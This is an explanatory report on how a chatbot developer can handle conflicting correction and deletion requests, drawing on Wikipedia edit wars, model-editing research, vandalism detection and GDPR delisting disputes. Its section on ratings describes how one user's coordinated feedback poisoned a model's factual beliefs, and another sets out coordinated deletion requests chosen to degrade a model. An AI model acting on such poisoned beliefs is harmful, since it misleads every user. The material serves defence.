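The update therefore changed an extra 5% of answers, give or take 2.9 percentage points, or between about 11 and 39 of the 500. The whole range is above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the new model had changed only 45 answers, and 20 of those had also changed on the repeat, the difference would have been 1%, with a margin of about 2.6 points. The developer could not have told whether the update had a small side effect or none. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

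An average can also hide who is affected. If all 25 extra changes fell among the 200 questions about people close to the request, the rate there would be 12.5%. Someone has to read the changed answers, because some may be improvements and others may be serious errors. The developer should hold the release if the new model attributes the reprimand to the novelist even once, whatever the average is.

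After full retraining, the check shows how much users' answers will change but not why. Bogen and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data can answer quite differently, so many of the changes would be unrelated to Dr Keller's documents. To tell which changes were related, the developer would need to train a second new model with her documents included, and it would seldom pay for that.

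The developer should keep the 500 questions and its questions about the reprimand, and ask them all again after each later round of training, when unlearned material is most likely to return.

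## Handling requests that contradict or undo each other

Suppose the developer changes the year of the reprimand to 2014 because the patients' group asked. Dr Keller then asks for 2012 back, the developer agrees, and the group complains again. The answer could change every few weeks, and if the developer edits the weights each time, it also has to keep rechecking the novelist's answers. Wikipedia's editors have had disputes like this in public for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured how they start, end and start again.

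### Measuring an edit war

In *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011) tried to find edit wars automatically, in any language, using only page histories. Their program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the full text, for every version of an article. If two versions have the same hash, whoever saved the later one has reverted the editor whose change immediately followed the earlier one.

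Counting reverts is a poor guide, because editors also use them to remove vandalism. The peaceful article on Benjamin Franklin had more reverts than the one on the Gaza war. The researchers therefore counted only mutual reverts, in which each of two editors has reverted the other at least once. They gave each pair a weight equal to the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article. Administrators usually block vandals before they make many edits, so a pair that includes a vandal adds little. The controversy measure is:

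M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, Nʳ is the number the reverting editor has made, and E is the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts. The sum leaves out the pair with the largest weight, so a dispute between only two editors scores zero.

Suppose version 10 of an article about Dr Keller gives the year as 2012. Ben changes it to 2014 in version 11. Alba's version 12 is identical to version 10, so Alba has reverted Ben. Ben's version 13 is identical to version 11, so the two have now reverted each other. Alba and Carla also revert each other. A vandal blanks the page once and never returns, which adds no mutual revert. Alba has made 40 edits to the article, Ben 25 and Carla 10. Later Dana, who has made 30 edits, exchanges reverts with both Alba and Ben.

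| Pair | Smaller edit count | Before Dana joins | After Dana joins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alba and Ben | 25 | Left out | 25 |
| Alba and Carla | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alba and Dana | 30 | – | Left out |
| Ben and Dana | 25 | – | 25 |
| Sum | | 10 | 60 |
| Editors (E) | | 3 | 4 |
| M | | 30 | 240 |

One more experienced editor has multiplied the score by eight, though it is still far below 1,000, the level above which the researchers called an article controversial. To check the measure, they judged samples of 30 articles at different scores by hand, and found 60% controversial at a score of 1,000 and 97% at 5,600. Among the 30 highest-scoring articles in each of five languages, M was right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for counting the warning tags that editors had placed on disputed articles, although the tag count did slightly better in English.

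The fingerprints miss a revert if the editor also corrects a comma, because the texts are no longer identical. Also, not every revert signals a conflict. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) cites Wikipedia's advice to edit boldly, revert what seems unacceptable and then discuss it. On that advice, one revert is ordinary, but a long exchange of them is a warning sign. *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (2014) proposes an alternative to M, also based on mutual reverts, and says it separates conflict from collaboration better.

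### How wars end and restart

Edit wars affect few Wikipedia articles. Sumi and colleagues put the number at about 24,000 of the three million articles in English, or less than 1%. In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues found about 12,000 articles with a controversy score above 1,000 and fewer than 100 with a score above a million.

Most controversial Wikipedia articles, such as the one on the Muhammad cartoons in the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten*, go through a single edit war and then settle. The article on Iran has alternated between edit wars and calm periods, and the one on Barack Obama never settled for long. News about the subject can restart a war, and so can new editors who dislike the agreed text. In 44 articles about well-established facts and concepts, where news should matter little, Yasseri and colleagues found that a new war broke out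 about every 1,300 edits on average.

Iñiguez, Török and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment*, built a simulation to explain these patterns. Each simulated editor's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and so is the article's position. Editors move the article towards their own opinion if the two are too far apart, and otherwise move their opinion towards the article. Editors with similar opinions also persuade each other. If nobody joins or leaves, they always agree eventually, though it can take an extremely long time. If newcomers with random opinions keep replacing them, peace lasts only when the editors settle each dispute before the next serious dissenter arrives. The simulation is crude, but a chatbot's developer faces the same difficulty, since new users keep arriving who know nothing of earlier disputes.

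Critics of Wikipedia argue that the most persistent editors win. Yasseri and colleagues found some support for this in the discussions they read. They wrote that debates "rarely conclude on the basis of merit" and usually end when outsiders intervene, people become exhausted or one side clearly outnumbers the other. In many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score. In the simulation, too, some settings led editors to agree quickly on a view near one extreme, even though most had started near the middle.

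M stops rising when editors stop reverting each other, whether they have agreed or one side has given up, so the fact that most edit wars end doesn't refute the criticism.

### What Wikipedia does about them

Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, an editor may not make more than three reverts to a page within 24 hours. Partial reverts and reverts of different passages all count, and a fourth revert just after the 24 hours end normally counts as edit warring too. Administrators usually block a first offender for 24 hours. Being right about the content does not excuse edit warring, but the exemptions include removing obvious vandalism and poorly sourced, contentious claims about living people.

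The three-revert limit slows an edit war without deciding who is right. *Three-revert rule enforcement practices debated* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, describes an edit war over the encyclopedia's entry on race. One editor asked an administrator to block the other, and the administrator blocked them both. The rule also favours the side with more editors, since two allies can make six reverts a day against a lone opponent's three.

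Under the policy, editors should discuss their disagreement on the article's talk page. Yasseri and colleagues concluded that talk pages can reflect edit wars but do not dampen them. In English, articles with longer talk pages tend to have higher scores, while Hungarian editors generally revert each other without arguing. This is weak evidence against discussion, because the worst disputes would produce the most talk anyway.

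An administrator can also protect the page, which stops some or all editors from changing it. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) examined 1,545 occasions on which administrators tightened or loosened protection. Only 136 (8.8%) fell within ten edits of a switch between high and low conflict. Chance would have produced about 35, so protection has some connection with the level of conflict but seldom changes it. *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, 2023) compared pages that administrators protected after a request with similar pages that they left open. Protection, which blocks corrections as well as damage, improved articles that were already good and harmed poor ones.

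If discussion fails, editors can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion or open a Request for Comment, though about a third of these Requests expire unresolved. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, which the editors elect. Its rulings are binding, but they concern how people behaved. The Signpost's *Content arbitration* (2005) describes a proposal for a second committee that would choose between two versions of an article when the sides could not compromise. One arbitrator said he would not agree to consider content disputes.

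The committee still works in this way. Czarking0 (2026) reports in *Think, and not just about content* that a June case about supporters recruited to a dispute over Michael Jackson ended with indefinite bans for five accounts. Such a ban removes someone from the dispute but doesn't establish which version is correct. The remaining editors can settle that, but a developer can't leave it to users, because they have no way to edit the model's answer themselves.

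### Contradictory edits to a model

If an engineer edits a model's weights so that it gives the year as 2014, and later edits them so that it gives 2012, the later edit normally overwrites the earlier one. The year the model gives then depends on whose request the engineer handled last.

Edits made together interfere with each other instead. Suppose one edit should move a layer's output for the reprimand by r₁, towards 2012, and the other by r₂, towards 2014. The editing method described earlier looks for the change to the weights, Δ, with the smallest total squared error. Ignoring the term that protects other facts, it minimises:

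‖Δk\* − r₁‖² + ‖Δk\* − r₂‖²

The solution is Δk\* = (r₁ + r₂)/2, halfway between the two targets. That point may not represent 2013 or any other year, so the model may give either date or something else.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CollabEdit*, studied this problem in models that several organisations edit together. Each organisation edits its own copy and sends the change in weights to a central server, which merges the changes. The organisations keep the edit requests to themselves because these may contain private information. CollabEdit merges the changes as follows:

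Δ = Σ Δᵢ(C + KᵢKᵢᵀ) × (C + Σ KⱼKⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Δᵢ is the change from organisation i, KᵢKᵢᵀ is a summary of the patterns for the facts that organisation edited, and C is a similar summary of the model's existing knowledge. Each organisation has scaled its change to suit its own edits. The formula undoes that scaling, adds the changes and rescales the total as if one engineer had made all the edits at once.

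The researchers edited ten copies of GPT-2 XL, making 500 edits in each. They scored the merged model on whether the edits worked, still worked after rephrasing, and left related facts unchanged. A single model with all 5,000 edits scored 77.08. Merging the ten sets of changes by averaging them scored 39.15, adding them with a scaling factor scored 60.85, and CollabEdit scored 77.18.

To test conflicting edits, researchers took 5,000 edits that did not contradict each other and used GPT-3.5 to write a contradictory version of each. On GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the original edits alone produced the intended answer 92% of the time. Adding the contradictory versions lowered that rate to 49%, and lowered the rate on rephrased questions from 69% to 28%.

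Zheng and colleagues keep one edit from each conflicting pair and strengthen it with edits about related facts. In a test on 1,000 pairs, this raised the share of cases in which the model gave the chosen answer from 37% to 77.6%. They did not choose which edit to keep based on whether it was true. They acknowledge that they had no objective standard for deciding, and suggest a rule such as first come, first served.

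A correction can also fade even if no one challenges it. After 1,000 further rounds of edits about unrelated facts, GPT-J's accuracy on an older set of edits fell from 92% to 66%. Updating the summary of existing knowledge after every round kept accuracy at 84%.

In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) tried to combine CollabEdit's merging formula with AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that are safe for other facts. The combination failed because AlphaEdit scales its changes differently, so the formula no longer cancels the scaling. The combination also put about 14% of the merged change, by size, outside the safe directions. FedAlphaEdit fixes both problems by restricting the summaries to the safe directions before merging. The results below are for 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, divided among ten organisations except in the top row.

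| Method | Edits that worked | Neighbouring answers kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| All edits in one place | 97.08% | 64.43% |
| AlphaEdit with CollabEdit's merge | 79.69% | 60.24% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.67% | 66.38% |

The faulty merge did less harm with fewer organisations, as 94% of edits worked with two and 87% with five. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, the merge lowered the success rate from 98.28% to 93.53%, and FedAlphaEdit raised it to 96.40%.

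This is an improvement for organisations whose edits are compatible, but Sugawara and Okada leave conflicting edits to future work. Their method also assumes that all the organisations protect the same existing knowledge, and how they would agree on it remains an open question. People therefore still have to decide which year is right and which other answers an edit must not change. A developer should settle both before an engineer changes the weights, and should keep one list of current decisions and check every edit against it.

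### Keeping a decision settled

Four rules would stop most disputes from going round in circles. Each of them can also harm a requester who is right.

While a dispute is open, the chatbot should keep giving the last answer that the developer checked against evidence. Otherwise anyone could change the answer temporarily just by complaining. The drawback is that a wrong answer will stay up during the investigation. If users ask about Dr Keller 100 times a month and the investigation takes six weeks, up to 150 answers will contain the mistake. The developer should make an exception for serious accusations with no evidence, like the invented murders in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, and withdraw them at once. The rule also doesn't apply if Dr Keller asks for a restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR.

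The developer should also group all requests about one claim in a single file. Under CollabEdit's definition of a conflict, two requests conflict if they concern the same subject and property but give different values. Staff can then compare the evidence from both sides, counting a hundred copies of a letter as one piece of evidence. But a requester with a conclusive document may have to wait while staff read weaker submissions. To limit the delay, staff should read official documents first, and grouping should never postpone a legal deadline.

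Once the developer has decided, it should reopen the file only for new evidence, such as a document it has not seen, a change in the facts, or proof that it misread something. Suppose 24 people object to a settled date over twelve months, and each objection takes two weeks to examine. If every objection reopened the dispute and none overlapped, the date would be in dispute for 48 weeks. If only the two objections with new evidence did, it would be in dispute for four weeks. This rule is hardest on someone who is right but has no document to prove it. It also doesn't help someone whose evidence the developer read correctly but weighed badly. That person needs an appeal to a different decision-maker.

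New evidence can arrive gradually, with a newspaper cutting one month and a slightly better one the next. A three-month waiting period after each decision would let the developer review such material together, and would limit ordinary changes to about four a year. The developer should skip the wait for an official record, a court ruling or an error that could injure someone. A requester who is right but has only a good newspaper report could wait three months for a correction, which in Dr Keller's case could leave up to 300 answers uncorrected.

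The waiting period would affect the patients' group more than Dr Keller. The developer must normally answer Dr Keller within a month. The GDPR lets the developer refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, particularly repetitive ones, but the developer has to prove that they are. The patients' group has no such deadline and could have to wait the full three months. To reduce the unfairness, the developer should review the group's new evidence whenever a request from Dr Keller reopens the file.

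### The surgeon and the patients' group

Suppose the group writes in January with a newspaper report that dates the reprimand to 2014, and Dr Keller insists on 2012. The developer opens one file on the year. The developer has no settled answer to keep, because the model produced 2012 and nobody checked it. Until the developer decides, the chatbot can say that the reprimand happened more than ten years ago.

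In February the medical board sends a document dated 2014, and the developer settles on that year. In March several of Dr Keller's colleagues write that the year was 2012, but they enclose no documents. The developer adds their letters to the file and does not change the answer.

In April Dr Keller sends a letter from the board showing that the reprimand dates from 2012 and that the 2014 document records the dismissal of her appeal. Because the letter is an official record, the waiting period doesn't apply. She also asks for a restriction under Article 18, so the chatbot goes back to saying "more than ten years ago" for the week it takes to confirm the letter with the board. It then gives 2012 for the reprimand and 2014 for the failed appeal.

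Dr Keller was right from the start, and the chatbot gave patients the wrong year for about two months. If the developer had always followed the latest letter, it would have restored 2012 in March, but the group could have reversed that in April. Now the group can't reverse the correction without evidence that the board's letter is wrong.

Her request for deletion belongs in a separate file because it depends on different evidence. If the developer refused it because the official register still showed the reprimand, that entry's expiry would count as new evidence. The developer should note the expiry date and reopen the file itself, without making her apply again. It should also link the two files, since changing the reprimand's date from 2014 to 2012 may make the entry expire two years earlier. If the developer then grants the deletion, the group would need something new to have the reprimand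 restored, such as a second complaint against her. Repeating that patients deserve to know would not be enough, because the developer would already have weighed that argument.

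## Detecting vandalism and coordinated requests

Dr Keller and the patients' group each believe the year they give. A developer will also hear from people who know their claim is false, and from groups that coordinate many requests to achieve more than one person could. Bad changes to a shared source can spread widely. In 2017 a vandal altered Wikidata's entry on Bulgaria, and iPhones began giving the pop song "Despacito" as the country's national anthem (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, 2025).

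### How quickly bad edits disappear

In a 2009 study in The Signpost, the median time to correct vandalism on the English Wikipedia was four minutes, although some subtle vandalism lasted for months or years.

Software detects much of the vandalism on Wikipedia. Early bots looked for blacklisted words and other simple signs, and caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. ClueBot NG, which uses a different method, made between 1,500 and 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013, according to figures on Wikimedia Phabricator. It leaves the editor a message after each revert so that they can object.

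In the first half of 2011 the bot broke down four times, for days or weeks at a stretch. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these breakdowns as a natural experiment and found that the time it took to revert edits almost doubled while the bot was down. Other editors and tools eventually undid the damage.

A chatbot is less protected when vandalism detection fails, because its users can't see which requests the developer has granted. If the developer's detector failed for a week, nobody outside the company could take over.

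### Hoaxes that survive

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examines 21,218 Wikipedia articles about things that did not exist. Trusted editors check new Wikipedia articles in a process called patrol. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

A Wikipedia hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The true proportion of long-lived hoaxes is probably higher, because the study could count only those that somebody had found. Most of the hoaxes had few readers, but 24 received more than 10,000 views each. An article on the invented "Bicholim conflict" held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

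To find out why some hoaxes last, the researchers selected 301 that had survived for at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes caught at patrol, ordinary genuine articles, and genuine articles that editors had wrongly flagged.

| | Genuine | Genuine, wrongly flagged | Successful hoax | Failed hoax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Median length in words | 71 | 81 | 134 | 105 |
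| Median links to other articles | 12 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

Successful hoaxes were long and had about as many links as a genuine article. The wrongly flagged articles were true but looked amateurish. Appearance also misled people in a separate test, where they saw a hoax beside a genuine article and had to pick the hoax without looking anything up. They were right 66% of the time. A classifier scored 86% on the same pairs because it could also use the author's history and check whether other articles already mentioned the subject.

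Some hoaxers seem to have planned for the last of these checks. For 24% of successful hoaxes, the first mention elsewhere on Wikipedia was added less than an hour before the hoax appeared, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. Anonymous editors added 45% of the first mentions of successful hoaxes, compared with 19% for genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these editors were the hoaxers themselves.

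A developer handling requests should expect some people to create the sources they cite. Somebody who wants the chatbot to give the date as 2014 could put up a web page with that date and cite it a day later. Reports published long before the request are better evidence.

### Mistakes about new and anonymous editors

Automatic detectors also treat honest people unfairly, some more than others. *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata* (Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that detectors gave to harmless edits. WDVD, the most accurate detector of the time, gave harmless edits an average score of 0.1215 when the user was anonymous and 0.0004 when the user was registered, a ratio of 311 before rounding. Harmless edits by people in their first hour on the site scored on average 173 times as high as everyone else's.

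These are ratios of average scores, so they don't mean that WDVD wrongly flagged anonymous editors 311 times as often. But the score affects which edits reviewers look at and which ones software reverts automatically. In one example, an anonymous editor and a registered editor both entered that the German politician Guido Westerwelle died in Cologne, and the anonymous edit scored about 900 times as high.

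The detector had picked up a real pattern. In the data used to build it, 9% of anonymous edits were vandalism, compared with 0.03% of registered users' edits. But a detector that relies on this pattern will treat honest anonymous editors and vandals alike. Heindorf and colleagues built another detector, FAIR-S, that ignores who made the edit. It cut the ratio from 311 to 12 and still had about a 96% chance of scoring a random piece of vandalism above a random harmless edit.

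Human reviewers were also biased against anonymous editors. In a sample of 1,103 harmless edits they had reviewed, they reverted 103 of the 126 anonymous ones (82%) and 42 of the 977 from registered users (4%). Sending doubtful cases to a person therefore doesn't remove the bias, and a detector trained on reviewers' decisions will learn it.

Wikimedia's own scoring system, ORES, had the same problem. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) reports that its model could cut the work of patrolling edits by 98%, but acknowledges that it was "strongly weighted" against new and anonymous contributors regardless of the quality of their work. *ORES* (2019) describes a test for this bias. The researchers scored a set of edits, then scored it again with every edit labelled as coming from an anonymous or new editor. With the new labels, one type of model flagged nearly all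 the edits as damaging, while another still distinguished good edits from bad.

Wikidata still used ORES to detect vandalism in May 2025, when Trokhymovych and colleagues compared it with a new detector that turns each change into text and has a language model read it. To find 99% of the vandalism, patrollers would have to review 55% of edits with ORES and 29% with the new detector. ORES flagged anonymous editors' work 5.7 times as often as registered users' work, and the new detector flagged it 4.4 times as often. Some of that gap is legitimate, since anonymous users vandalise more.

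A version that ignored the editor's identity lowered the figure to 2.1, but it was less accurate, and the researchers kept the identity information. They had not deployed the new detector, which still needed testing with Wikidata's editors. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) describes a similar detector that also reduced the bias without removing it. Its accuracy differed between anonymous and registered editors by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 for ORES.

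The bias would be worse for a chatbot's developer, because nearly everyone who asks for a deletion is a newcomer. Dr Keller, for example, may write to the company once in her life. Reputation agencies and law firms have long records, so a detector that rated experienced requesters as more trustworthy would favour professionals over the people the law is meant to protect. A developer can run the ORES test on its own detector by submitting the same request from a new account and an established one.

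### Why most flagged requests are honest

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 requests and 2% of them are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged requests, or about 27%, are malicious. In general, if *r* is the share of requests that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags, then:

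share of flagged requests that are malicious = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

The result is low because honest requests outnumber malicious ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. This has happened on Wikidata, where one filter rule tags edits in which a new user changes something. In the data Heindorf and colleagues studied, the rule tagged 14,452 edits, about 70% of which were harmless.

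If the developer refused every flagged request automatically, it would turn away 490 honest people to stop 180 dishonest ones. Those refusals would also be hard to defend under the GDPR, because the developer must prove that a request is manifestly unfounded, and a flag that is wrong 73% of the time is weak evidence.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching more of the malicious requests. Even if the detector caught all 200 malicious requests, only 29% of the requests it flagged would be malicious. For that share to reach 90%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of honest requests, which is 20 people instead of 490.

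A flag is still a good reason to look more closely. At 20 minutes each, the 670 flagged requests would take about 223 hours, less than two full-time reviewers spend on cases in a month. The reviewers should read each request before they see its score, since Heindorf and colleagues warn that directing people to high-scoring edits first can reinforce their prejudices. They should also read some unflagged requests, though this is a slow way to find what the detector misses. Only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged requests are malicious, so a random sample of 100 would contain none about 81% of the time.

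### Forged evidence

Some dishonest requests look ordinary. The businessman who sent Google forged proof of his acquittal was a single requester with an apparently strong case, and nothing in Google's account suggests that his first request looked suspicious. A call to the court might have exposed him at the start.

A developer can't call a court about every request, but it should ask the issuer to confirm that a document is genuine when the document would decide the case and the information at stake is serious, such as a fraud conviction or harm to a patient. This check matters most if official records let a requester skip a waiting period, because that gives people a reason to forge them.

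Until the issuer replies, the developer should make only changes that it can easily undo, such as adding a filter.

Reputation agencies are harder to judge. Some of their clients have good claims but don't want to fill in forms, so hiring an agency isn't a sign of dishonesty. But if an agency submits one forged document, the developer should recheck the evidence in that agency's other cases, as Google did with the businessman's earlier request.

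### People who react to other people's deletions

A developer can see other effects only by looking at many requests together. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) points out that researchers usually test unlearning by deleting training examples at random, whereas real people have reasons for asking. The paper describes two ways people's requests can depend on more than their own data.

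Adaptive requesters can see how earlier deletions have changed the model before they decide whether to request one themselves. In the paper's example, Alice tries a new chatbot whose developer carries out each deletion immediately. The chatbot reveals nothing about her, so she doesn't make a request. A few weeks later, after several deletions, it starts repeating her personal information, and she asks the developer to remove that information.

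Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and first lets the public test the model and request deletions. Bob finds nothing about himself, so he makes no request. The company then processes everyone else's requests together and publishes the resulting model, which does repeat his personal information. Bob had no chance to test this version before its release.

Removing some people's data can expose others, as the experiments with pictures and email addresses showed, so Bob's bad luck is quite plausible. Alice's behaviour isn't suspicious either, even though a system might detect that her request followed a wave of others. A company in the same position as Bob's should let people retest the model after the deletions, before it publishes the weights.

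People who belong to a group can coordinate their deletion requests. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance novelists whose books a company has used to train a model. The members vote, and all of them ask for deletion. By contrast, participants in a medical study who don't know one another's names have to decide separately, knowing only their own data and what they can learn from the model.

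### How much damage coordination could do

The paper considers the worst case, in which the requesters want to make the model as inaccurate as possible and may delete *k* training examples. It measures the damage as the increase in the model's error rate after the deletions.

The mathematics uses a very simple model that answers several types of yes-or-no question. If its training data contain at least one example of a type, it always answers that type correctly. Otherwise it answers at random and is right half the time. Deleting examples therefore reduces accuracy only when no examples of a type are left.

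Suppose there are two equally common types of question, and the training data happen by chance to contain 480 examples of one and 520 of the other. The requesters can delete up to 500 examples. If they delete 500 from the larger set, 20 remain and the model is as accurate as before. If they delete all 480 from the smaller set, the model has to guess on half of all questions, and its error rate rises by 25 percentage points.

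A coordinated group can count the examples and attack the smaller set. Each type has roughly a 50% chance of having no more than 500 examples, so the group fails only when both have more, which happens a quarter of the time. People acting separately can't see the counts and succeed about half the time. The expected damage is:

- Coordinated: ¾ × ¼ = 3/16
- Separate: ½ × ¼ = 1/8

Coordination therefore makes the worst case 1.5 times as bad. Cianfarani and Cohen work out similar ratios for the other combinations, assuming that the developer retrains from scratch after each deletion.

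| Comparison of the most damaging requesters | Ratio of damage |
|---|---|
| Coordinated against separate, neither adaptive | At least 1.5 |
| Coordinated against separate, both adaptive | At least 1.5 |
| Adaptive against non-adaptive, acting separately | At least about 1.06 |
| Adaptive against non-adaptive, coordinated | Exactly 1 |

A coordinated group gains nothing by adapting its requests as deletions happen, because the group already knows all the data. The final model depends only on which examples are deleted, so a group with unlimited computing power could choose the most damaging set at the start. Separate requesters gain a little from adapting because they learn something from each deletion about the data they can't see. Nobody has yet worked out how large the other three ratios could be.

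The researchers also tested real image classifiers. They trained a ResNet18 network on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, then deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining each time. Deleting pictures at random lowered accuracy to 83.2%, at least four percentage points below its starting level. Deleting the most valuable pictures first lowered it to 81.6%. They ranked the pictures by estimated Shapley value, which is a picture's average contribution to accuracy when added to different subsets of the data. When they recalculated these values during the deletions, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

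This result is consistent with the theorem, even though adapting made an enormous difference to a requester who could see all the data. The theorem applies to a perfect choice of deletions, while Shapley values are only a rule of thumb, which works better when the requester keeps updating it. A group with the full training set and enough computers could simulate the retraining privately and submit the whole list at once, so hiding the updated models would not stop it.

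Two simpler strategies, deleting the pictures that the network classified most confidently and deleting those most exposed to privacy attacks, gained almost nothing from adapting when the network was retrained. A version of the Shapley strategy for people acting separately did less damage than random deletion, probably because its estimates were poor. With SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method, accuracy barely fell after 9,000 deletions, and adapting made much less difference.

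Cianfarani and Cohen call the experiments a proof of concept. They used one network and one set of pictures, and the developer took no defensive steps, such as adding new data to replace what it had lost. The requesters also removed 36% of the training data, which no group is likely to manage with a large chatbot. A narrow subject is more vulnerable, because the training data may include only a few dozen documents on it. People can also construct deletion requests specifically to damage a model. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025) covers this more direct threat.

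### When a group has good reasons

Coordination is poor evidence of bad faith. The novelists in the example may simply object to a company using their books, and a vote is a sensible way to decide what to do. Researchers call it a data strike when people withhold their data to pressure a technology company. Cianfarani and Cohen add that a group could use deletions to remove harmful behaviour from a model.

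Suppose the medical board reprimanded twelve surgeons in 2012, and all of them ask for deletion through their professional association, using the same template. A detector that looks for duplicate text would flag all twelve requests. But the GDPR gives each surgeon a separate right, and the developer has to judge each case on its own facts. Some may still be on the public register, while others may have left medicine.

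The combined effect of the deletions still matters. After eleven, a journalist could still learn from the chatbot that the board had reprimanded a surgeon that year. After the twelfth, the chatbot's answers might include no reprimands, although nobody had decided that the public should lose that information. The developer can avoid this by unlinking each surgeon's name from the reprimand but keeping an anonymous record of the board's actions. It should also check answers about the board after every batch of related requests, because checking one request at a time could miss the loss.

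### Changing a model through ratings

People may be able to change a chatbot's answers by rating them, without sending a request. One thumbs-down has very little influence on a model, but many ratings aimed at the same claim can have a lot. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user who could only write prompts and rate the answers could change what a seven-billion-parameter model treated as fact. Once the developer trained on the ratings, the change affected everyone who used the model.

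The researchers first tried to make the model Zephyr-7B-beta treat an imaginary animal as real. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which came from the attacker. The model preferred the false claim on 5% of the test questions before training and on 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. When the attacker could write directly into the training data, the figure rose to 97%.

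A later experiment used false financial news, such as a sudden jump in American unemployment. With 1,000 of the attacker's ratings and 2,000 ordinary ones, the model preferred the false story 85% of the time, up from about 27%. Raising the number of ordinary ratings to 10,000 reduced this only to 73%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60% throughout, so a developer that watched only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

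The evidence is limited. The tests covered one fairly small model and a handful of claims, and each question offered only two answers, so a model choosing at random would pick the false one half the time. The largest test used 10,000 ordinary ratings, while a popular chatbot may collect millions. Commercial developers may already filter out suspicious ratings, but they publish too little for outsiders to know. However, a 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also appears with a second training method, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of the first.

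A developer can limit how many ratings from one account enter the training data, and can test specific facts before and after each update. It should also avoid using ratings to settle disputes about facts, as far as possible. If answers that date Dr Keller's reprimand to 2012 receive 250 thumbs-downs, an employee should look for the board's decision, just as they would after one letter from the patients' group.

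## Giving notice, hearing appeals and reaching copies of the model

Suppose the developer grants Dr Keller's request, filters the reprimand out of answers about her and stops the chatbot from fetching the newspaper article. The developer has to tell her the outcome. If it had refused, it would have had to give her reasons specific to her case, as the Milan court required of Google. Deciding whether to tell the newspaper is harder, and regulators argued with Google for years over much the same question.

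### Google's notices to website owners

After the 2014 ruling, Google began telling website owners when it delisted one of their pages. It gave the page's address and explained that someone had made a request under data protection law, but did not name the requester. Fortune (2014) quotes Google telling regulators that the notices make it possible to correct mistakes, and that owners' replies had led it to reinstate some results.

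Owners could often work out who had asked. If a page mentions only one person, the owner knows who it was. Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen (now IMY), explains in *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2020) that if a page mentions several people, the owner can search for each name until the page fails to appear. In *Communicating responsibilities* (2017), David Erdos, a Cambridge law lecturer, reports that some owners then republished the page at a new address, posted lists of delisted pages or ran a news story about the removal. Fortune gives the example of a man who had objected to a 2002 story about an American regulator's case. A new article then reminded readers of the same events, and he would have had to file another request to delist it.

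In November 2014, the EU's data protection authorities jointly declared routine notices to publishers unlawful. They accepted that a search engine might contact a publisher before deciding a particularly difficult case, as long as the search engine protected the requester. Spain's authority fined Google 150,000 euros in 2016 over notices concerning three people. Tech Monitor reported that Google later pointed to a judgment of 9 March 2020 in which a Spanish court overturned that authority's ban. The day after the judgment, Sweden's authority fined Google 75 million kronor, about 7 million euros, partly for notifying publishers.

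The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (2020) concluded that Google had sent a large number of notices, because it had removed 5,690 addresses after Swedish requests in less than nine months. In one complaint the authority followed up, Google had blocked a newspaper article, but the newspaper put the same text at a new address and it reappeared in the search results. Google required a new request for every address, so the person had to keep checking for new copies. The decision doesn't establish that a notice prompted the newspaper to republish, but the authority found the risk clear enough to conclude that sending notices "puts the right to delisting out of effect".

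Google argued that notifying a page's owner might persuade them to delete the page, and that it protected the public from mistaken removals. The authority called the first benefit hypothetical. On the second, it said that owners can't judge whether a decision was wrong because they don't know what the requester told Google. That answer is incomplete, because an owner may know something Google doesn't, for example that a higher court restored a conviction. Google had already reinstated results because of owners' replies.

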